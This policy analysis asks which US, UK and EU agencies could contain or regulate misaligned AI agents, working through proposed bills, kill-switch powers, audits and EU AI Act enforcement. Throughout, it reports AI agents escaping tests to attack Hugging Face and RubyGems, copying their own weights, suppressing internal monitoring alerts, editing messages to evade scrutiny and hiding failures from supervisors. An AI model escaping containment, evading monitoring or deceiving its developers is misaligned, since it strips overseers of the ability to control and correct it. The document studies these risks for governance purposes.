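The developer has the best chance of noticing that a model's weights are being copied elsewhere, because the files are large and the transfer or the bill may look unusual. The hosting companies see only a paying customer. CISA monitors federal civilian networks, but CISA, the NCSC and ENISA don't routinely check what customers run on commercial servers. If the developer misses the transfer, the first to notice may be the victim of whatever the copy does next, as Hugging Face was in July.

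The developer could then call CISA or the FBI, but it may have no duty to call either. A 2022 law requires CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours, but an AI developer may not count as such an operator. Reporting to the NCSC is largely voluntary. EU law gives a hosting company 24 hours to send its national authorities a first warning of a significant incident, but the company in Helsinki might reasonably think it hasn't had one, because its systems work and the customer is paying.

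If CISA does hear, it can quickly warn the NCSC, with which it works closely, and the national response teams in Finland and India. ENISA could help if the copies spread to more EU countries.

If the servers are in the developer's name, the developer can easily shut them down by cancelling them. If the copies have moved to accounts under false names, the hosting companies could close those accounts for breaking their terms of service, and most companies probably would if CISA or the NCSC asked. If a company refuses, the agencies have little authority to force it.

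| Agency | What it could do | Where its authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Warn companies, help victims who ask, and order federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected systems | It cannot order a private company to shut down a customer's server |
| NCSC | Warn, advise and help victims, with access to GCHQ's intelligence | It is not a regulator, so the police or a court would have to compel a British company |
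| ENISA | Help national response teams share information and coordinate | It cannot give orders to companies or to national authorities |

In Virginia, the FBI would need a judge's approval. In 2021, a court let the bureau delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers without first asking the owners. But a search warrant requires probable cause connected to a crime. Early on, investigators could plausibly suspect a human thief. If they later learned from the logs that nobody had intended any of it, a warrant might be harder to justify, for the same reason that a prosecution would be.

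Only Finnish authorities could issue an order in Helsinki. India's response team, CERT-In, can legally give directions to data centres, so a cybersecurity agency can have more than an advisory role. However, the Americans and the British could only ask CERT-In to use that power.

Delay matters because the copies may be making more copies. Suppose each copy attacks k computers before somebody removes it, and each attack has a chance p of producing a working copy. On average, a copy then leaves kp successors, and the number of copies tends to grow if kp is above 1. A copy would need 17 attempts to pass that point if p is Palisade's 6%, and two if p is 81%. Agencies can lower p by using advice to persuade companies to fix weaknesses in their systems. Lowering k means getting copies removed sooner, and a power to compel hosting companies would help with that.

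Someone would also have to confirm that no copies remained. Police can often disable a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by seizing the few servers that send it commands. But in Palisade's experiment, each finished copy held the full weights and depended on no other machine, so one overlooked server could restart the spread. None of the three agencies clearly has the duty to count the copies or declare the incident over.

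### Powers, knowledge and money

Congress could fill part of the gap in authority, and one proposal would give Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, the power to shut models down. Even without new law, the agencies' guidance carries some weight. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to anticipate stricter compliance expectations and to keep records of how they reduce the risks. A court might treat the guidance as evidence of reasonable care, as courts already do with some voluntary standards.

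Giving the agencies a view of what happens inside AI companies would be harder. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models and information about their training before release, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model with ordinary abilities and a strong tendency to deceive its operators might pass. The review would also come too late to stop anything the model did during training or internal use.

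Cybersecurity staff are experts in how intruders get in and what they leave behind. Explaining why a model learned to cheat during training takes different expertise, and in Britain the people who study that question work at AISI. After the July incident, the NCSC helped with security while AISI investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* shows a similar division: the NCSC works with AISI on cyber threats, while a separate research programme, the Alignment Project, covers loss of control. Together the two bodies have much of the knowledge an owner would need, but neither can order a developer to stop.

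Even a well-informed agency might give the problem low priority. Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's results were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. An agency that shared this view would reasonably focus on the criminals first.

CISA in particular has few people to spare. It lost about 1,000 employees in 2025, roughly a third of its workforce. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed a budget of about $2.68 billion for the fiscal year that had begun in October, $77 million (3%) more than the year before. According to MeriTalk, the proposal includes more than $60 million for hiring into critical positions. At $200,000 per employee per year, that would pay for about 300 people. At least $5 million, about 0.2% of the budget, would go to AI-assisted security testing for civilian agencies, which has little to do with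 runaway agents.

In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, head of security at Trellix, which sells security products, described the government's current efforts on agents as "barely starting". Soto has a commercial interest in the subject, but federal help for companies that use agents still consists mostly of frameworks and guidance.

### Containment without a motive

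Someone who favours the cybersecurity agencies could accept most of these limits and reply that containment works the same way whatever the agent's motive. A security team can disconnect a server without knowing why the program on it is misbehaving. AISI's incident supports this. The security team contained it in about an hour, almost three months before the institute published its analysis of the model's behaviour. If officials had needed to settle what the agent "knew" before choosing a department, they would have been far too slow.

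People trained to deal with human hackers may even have an advantage over people trained to deal with faulty software, because they expect an opponent to react. When somebody publicly challenged the agent attacking the open-source project, it edited its earlier messages and considered returning under a new identity. Another agent left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and used them.

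The reply is convincing for an agent that has broken into someone else's systems, but much weaker for one that stays on its developer's machines and uses only the access it was given. If such an agent secretly put errors into safety research, there would be no intrusion to contain, and the security team would have no obvious reason to investigate.

Containment also leaves the cause in place. Police can sometimes arrest human hackers, but when the attacker is a model, the training process that produced it still exists, and the next model it produces may behave the same way. Even if officials removed the model from every server in all four countries, CISA, the NCSC and ENISA could not make the developer change how it trains its models.

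## Which US federal department could take the job

No American agency clearly has the power to make a developer change how it trains a model. Members of Congress have proposed giving powers over AI developers to the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy and to the National Security Agency (NSA), and President Trump has set up a task force. The bills differ a good deal in the dangers they cover, and one that two representatives introduced because of the Hugging Face attack might not have applied to that attack.

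### What exists already

CAISI is the obvious place to start because it already tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It writes voluntary guidance and evaluates models that companies choose to show it before release.

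No statute establishes CAISI, so the department could rename it again or close it. Its staff and budget depend on the department and the yearly spending bills. It cannot fine anyone or require them to hand over a model. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later split up, would have established CAISI by law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, CAISI's work would have included voluntary standards on model tampering and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a similar provision for a Center for AI Security and Innovation.

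Even the June draft would have made CAISI only the lead administrator of the safety rules, leaving enforcement to the federal attorney general and state attorneys general. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends this arrangement on the ground that the federal government would not be a single point of failure.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation. It told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or permits. Even a developer that takes part may already have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned agent could do harm in that time.

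Commerce does have one strong power, export controls, which it used in June. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the department placed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

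So a federal department took two frontier models off the market without any AI statute. It acted because the bypass let people misuse Fable 5 to find and exploit software flaws. Export controls would be a clumsy way to deal with misalignment, because they limit who can have a technology and would probably not stop a developer's American staff from continuing to train a dangerous model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

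On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the group to systems smarter than people. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

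Trump said the Force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. According to *The Task Force Is Real*, from the anonymous newsletter The White Rabbit Report (2026), Politico obtained the group's charter, which gives it 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, overregulation and standards for models. If the clock started on October 4, the report is due on about February 1, 2027, although the charter allows an extension. The Force does not seem to have published any interim findings by early December.

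A report on risks would count as assessment. Clayton's group could also decide which department leads in an emergency, but it cannot give itself statutory powers over companies.

The Justice Department has since formed its own task force to work with Clayton's, coordinate investigations, set priorities for prosecutors and advise on legislation. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the memorandum creating it describes the dangers as "misuse" by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A careless developer might fall under "other unlawful conduct", but the memorandum mainly concerns people who use AI to do wrong. This fits the contrast in the orphan argument, since within five weeks of the Force's creation the Justice Department had announced a body to deal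 with misuse, but no department had announced one for misalignment.

### The rival bills

Congress had passed none of the bills below by early December 2026. Any bill it has not passed by January 3, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

| Bill | Agency | Risks covered | Trigger | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Loss of control, defined broadly, among other dangers | A developer wants to deploy an advanced model | Compulsory evaluation | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
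| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security, with CISA deciding the details of coverage | Catastrophic incidents, including loss of control | An incident outside structured testing, in a system offered to others | Orders to slow or shut down a system; fines of up to $20 million a day | House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce regulations | Serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons | First release or a substantial modification | Review of up to 60 days; release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced November 10; two House committees |
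| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Commerce | Help with weapons, serious autonomous wrongdoing and evasion of control | An incident for reports; an imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders | Orders to suspend development, release or internal use; fines of up to $10 million per violation per day | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Commerce, reportedly through an Office of AI Security | The July risks, with new attention to AI that builds AI | More kinds of incident for reports | Extra disclosure and audits | Summary only; Obernolte has not signed on |
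| SAFE AI Act | None named in the sponsors' announcement | Safety of frontier models generally | A "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Civil penalties and a targeted power to stop models | Outline released November 19 |

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the most complete responsibility for the risk of misaligned AI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules and receive incident reports, private auditors would monitor the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a dangerous model. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on how the department used that power, so lawmakers would have an official to question.

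By contrast, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have said a good deal about duties and little about who would enforce them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said they were still coordinating with the committees of jurisdiction, which have their own reasons to care about the choice of agency. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, would lead the testing of models.)

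### Whether the kill switch would have worked in July

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working means of stopping their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after a loss of control. The department would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

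The bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A government lawyer could argue that they were no longer in the test once they reached Hugging Face's servers, and a court might agree.

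The other condition is harder to get around, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model that drove the attack. Roll Call describes the attacker as a combination of that model and OpenAI's GPT, so the department might have been able to act against a part already on sale. It would have had much less authority over the unreleased part, which was the one OpenAI quarantined.

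The law also covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and training it cost more than $100 million in computing. Read literally, the revenue test exempts a new model, because nobody has earned anything from it yet. CISA, which would decide many details of what the law covers, could perhaps avoid this by treating successive versions of a chatbot as one system.

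Finally, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI discovered the problem on July 19, so it could have waited until August 3 to report it, three weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A shutdown power is not much use against a fast-moving agent if the official who holds it learns of the incident from the victim or the newspapers.

There is a case for exempting tests. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it, and a law that treated every such result as an emergency would discourage that research. But a test can do damage if its containment fails. Lieu and Moran could keep the exemption for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and remove it for behaviour that gets out.

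### What counts as a catastrophe, and as deception

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. Its emergency power extends to a model that a company is still developing or uses only internally, so the Commerce Secretary would not have to wait for a release. The power depends on the definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one in which the model does any of the following:

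- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

So evading control counts only if it could kill or injure many people or destroy a lot of property. None of the known incidents of 2026 did damage on that scale. The Secretary could still have acted against OpenAI's model by finding that it might later do far more damage, but that would have been hard to show before the attack.

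The threshold for incident reports is lower, because a developer would have to report any loss of control, whatever the damage. The July text does not define "loss of control", so one company might report a deleted database and another only a model that nobody could stop. The Under Secretary's powers to write rules do not obviously include defining the term.

The list of reportable incidents already included deception of developers in July, before Trahan's revision. The clause applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation meant to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

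The exemption for evaluations is narrower than the one in the kill-switch bill. OpenAI had designed its July test to measure hacking, so an agent that deceived OpenAI during the test could still have triggered a report. The condition about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts inside the company, but its lawyers could have argued that nothing the agents did made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The developer would make that judgement first, so the Under Secretary might never hear of a case the developer decided not to report.

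According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These audits would be useful for addressing misalignment because a model that builds its successor could pass on a goal that nobody intended. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, has also sought to add language on containing models since the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

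Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review a model's abilities more than its tendencies. Each review could take up to 30 days, with one 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish on time. An understaffed agency could therefore let a dangerous model be released by missing the deadline.

An amendment to the annual defence bill, filed in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, has a much broader definition. It defines an AI security risk to include the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce its developer's or the government's ability to monitor, contain or terminate it (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment mentions deceptive and evasive behaviour, applies during training and testing, and sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss for this kind of risk. It would cover almost everything that worries people about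 misalignment. But it creates no agency to deal with the risk and leaves companies to manage it. It would protect them from competition law when they share safety information or, after notifying the attorney general, agree to delay a model.

### Auditors who do not exist yet

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would check the largest developers instead of Commerce. Each company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an organisation that the Under Secretary had licensed. The auditors could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. With that access, they might have come across the agents' message board in May.

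The auditors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple reading the model passes. If the true chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of a misalignment disaster from a 6% chance with any confidence, and the company pays the auditor who has to choose.

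The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose outside audits and evaluations of severe risks rely on methods that do not yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that the government must supply independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists, and could gradually hand the work over if one develops. This would require a much larger public body than the FRONTIER Act provides for. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to write several sets of rules.

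### Commerce, which also promotes the industry

The case for Commerce is mostly practical. Its staff already test models and know the companies, and courts already look to standards from NIST, which is part of the department. The June export controls also count in its favour, because officials who are supposed to help American business were willing to interrupt one of the country's leading AI companies.

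Its other dealings with the industry are less reassuring. Commerce decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China, and records released in November show it had approved nearly 880,000 by May. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, its agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them; the case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions.

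Commerce would face the same pressure whenever a safety order threatened a product launch, though none of this proves it would be soft on an AI developer. The July text offers little protection against that pressure, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and personally decides on emergency orders. Trahan's revision would reportedly put a Senate-confirmed official in charge of the new office. Senators could then question a nominee about misalignment before confirming them, though the president could still dismiss the official afterwards.

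Relying on Commerce carries a further risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an emergency order would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would settle who acts, but Homeland Security could not step in on that ground if Commerce hesitated. Congress could hardly pass both this clause and the AI Kill Switch Act without deciding which department prevails.

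The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules and receive reports on request. Under Trahan's revision, states could keep stricter laws, so some public body would still have a duty to watch developers if Commerce neglected the job.

### The security departments

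Homeland Security would bring CISA's experience containing intruders, which matters most once an AI agent has escaped. The department doesn't sell or promote AI, so it has less of a conflict of interest than Commerce. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it would have to help write the kill-switch rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

The need for secrecy is a better argument for the NSA. A developer has good reason to fear that a rival or a foreign spy will steal a model it hands over for testing, and the agency has secure computers and staff with clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testing groups lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also lists classified intelligence and expertise in cybersecurity and weapons among the federal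 government's advantages. Most of these advantages help with misuse. Intelligence about a foreign weapons programme, for example, would not help an official work out why a model had learned to cheat.

The same secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NSA was doing the job well. The public might learn only that a model had passed, but an agency responsible for the result has to let somebody see it. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a use for a model that is very good at hacking, and its reviewers might value abilities that a safety regulator would want to restrict.

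Clayton's office has similar access to secrets and is closer to the president, which is both its main strength and its main weakness for this job. A White House task force can get an answer from five departments in an afternoon, but it can drop a subject just as quickly, and nobody who reports to the president and his chief of staff can easily publish a finding that embarrasses them. The Force's charter reportedly covers overregulation as well as the risks of AI.

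### Energy or a new agency

The Department of Energy is a less obvious candidate, but it has technical advantages. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it employs people who are used to secrecy and to planning for rare disasters. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would also have it assess how likely a loss of control is, which the other bills mostly leave to developers and auditors. But the laboratories use AI heavily in their own research and work with the companies that make it, so the department would not be a disinterested judge. It also has no particular experience of responding to an AI agent that has escaped.

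Some politicians would rather create a new agency than give the job to an existing department. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has also called for an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Sanders and Casar list an AI's ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down as one sign of superintelligence, so they clearly have loss of control in mind.

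A new agency could make misalignment its mission, with no industry to promote and no older task for its staff to prefer. But it would need several years to hire people and learn the work, and during that time it might be weaker than CAISI is now. Under the other bills, developers can carry on while officials get organised. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would cost companies money every month until the agency existed, which would give them a strong reason to help Congress set one up. The pause also makes the bill much harder to pass.

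## The EU AI Office and its mandate over loss of control

The European Union already has a public body with some of the powers that the American bills would create. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Those companies must deal with the risk of losing control of their most capable models, so the Office is the best counterexample to the premise that no existing body's mission covers misalignment.

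### How loss of control entered the law

The Office's mandate over loss of control depends on the term "systemic risk", because no article of the Act assigns loss of control to the Office by name. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

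That could describe almost any large harm. Recital 110 gives examples, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. (A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties.) European lawmakers agreed on this text about two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They put the risk into law without first living through a disaster, which is some evidence against Wiener's theory.

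A model comes under the systemic-risk rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

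6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the threshold. The number is a rough proxy for what a model can do and has nothing to do with what it tends to do. A small model with badly misaligned goals would escape the rules unless the Commission designated it individually, and the developer of a large one can try to show that it is exceptionally harmless.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

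The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes of a loss of control. It also tells developers to examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, whereas the NSA review in the proposed American AI Security Act would concentrate on abilities.

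### One model from training to fine

Suppose a Californian developer with €20 billion in annual turnover has signed the Code and trains a model that it plans to sell in Europe.

1. **Notification (Article 52).** The training run will take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the threshold, so officials should hear of the model before customers do.
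2. **Risk assessment (Article 55).** In tests, the model sometimes hides its failures from the people supervising it. The developer compares this with limits that it set for itself under the Code, adds more monitoring and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. **Safety report (Commitment 7 of the Code).** The developer sends the AI Office a report justifying that decision, normally by the day of release. It doesn't have to wait for approval.
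4. **Incident report (Article 55 and Commitment 9).** Three months later, an agent running on the model copies the model's weights to a rented server. The Code gives the developer five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report on a serious security breach of this kind.
5. **Alert (Article 90).** The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, suspects a concrete risk to the EU and sends a formal alert. The Commission can also act without one.
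6. **Evaluation (Articles 91 and 92).** The Commission demands documents. If these are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.
7. **Restriction or withdrawal (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
8. **Fine (Article 101).** If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the maximum is €600 million.

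Developers' legal duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but for models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers under Articles 90 to 93 and its power to fine these developers began on August 2, 2026.

This system is strong on paper. The five-day deadline is a third of what the AI Kill Switch Act would allow in the United States, and the maximum fine is far larger than the basic penalties California is seeking from OpenAI. Article 93 refers to the Commission "requesting" a withdrawal, but a company that ignores the request can face the fine.

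The least demanding step is the developer's own decision that the risk is acceptable. The Office can challenge that decision, but the model may already have millions of users by the time the Office has read the report.

### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins by their AI agents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the Commission knew about the Hugging Face attack before any of the American attorneys general publicly responded to it. It could do little with this information at first, because OpenAI went public 12 days before its enforcement powers began.

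The Office first used those powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models how they protect the models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The figure of 30 requests often cited in news reports is therefore a poor measure of the Office's work on safety. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, dates the first requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the Office's approach before August very cooperative.

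In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By then the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A report is required only for a "serious incident", and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

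This ambiguity matters for misalignment. The definition in Article 3(49) covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that deceives its developer for a month before being caught may have caused none of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

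At a meeting on October 9, members of the scientific panel warned the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. This account comes from Euronews, as retold by the little-known site Bot Mutiny in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If it is accurate, the Office's advisers have told it that misalignment is getting worse. There is no public sign that the panel has sent a formal alert.

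On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns misalignment itself, and a prosecutor would have had no particular reason to ask it.

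Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the two companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always seem to know what their agents were doing. Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and said investigations could follow.

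By early December the Commission had not announced any order or fine against an AI developer under the new powers. Four months is not long for a case of this kind, but just before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

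### Models that have not left the laboratory

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the main agent ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Article 2(8)). Its definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models still used for research, development or prototyping. Under Recital 97, a company's purely internal use of its own model should not trigger the Act's duties for such models, as long as the use isn't essential for providing a product to others and doesn't affect people's rights.

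Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, was less certain. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports his view that experts have reached no clear consensus and that the difficulty comes from regulating AI with a law about products.

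The Commission's general reply, which it gave Soares, is that a developer's duties cover a model's entire life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission apparently compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

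These positions are consistent if the company later sells the model, because the duties would then also cover its training, and the Office could ask for the developer's earlier assessments. They are harder to reconcile if the company keeps the model for itself. One could argue that the Act still applies, because Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an unintended escape.

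A court might accept the Commission's broad reading, since the agents reached a company with European customers. Even then, the Office would gain authority over an unreleased model only after the model had escaped. It would have no authority over an agent that stayed on its developer's machines and quietly put errors into safety research. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that a model that helps build its successor is essential to the company's products, so Recital 97 doesn't exempt it. That argument seems reasonable, but it would be new.

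The remedies also work poorly for unreleased models, since the Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. In Soares's account, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has shut one model down and is now using another. He would rather regulators make clear what they can require in future, such as keeping agents off the internet until the company has fixed the safety problems.

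### Companies abroad and companies outside the Code

The Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. The August requests went to Chinese companies too, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission has power over these companies because they want to sell in Europe. If a developer does not offer its most dangerous model there, the duties probably don't apply to that model. Foreign governments can also delay the Commission's work. American export controls made it wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again.

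Large fines could also provoke retaliation. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". Virkkunen has replied that incidents like the Hugging Face attack cross borders, and she is seeking wider agreements through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

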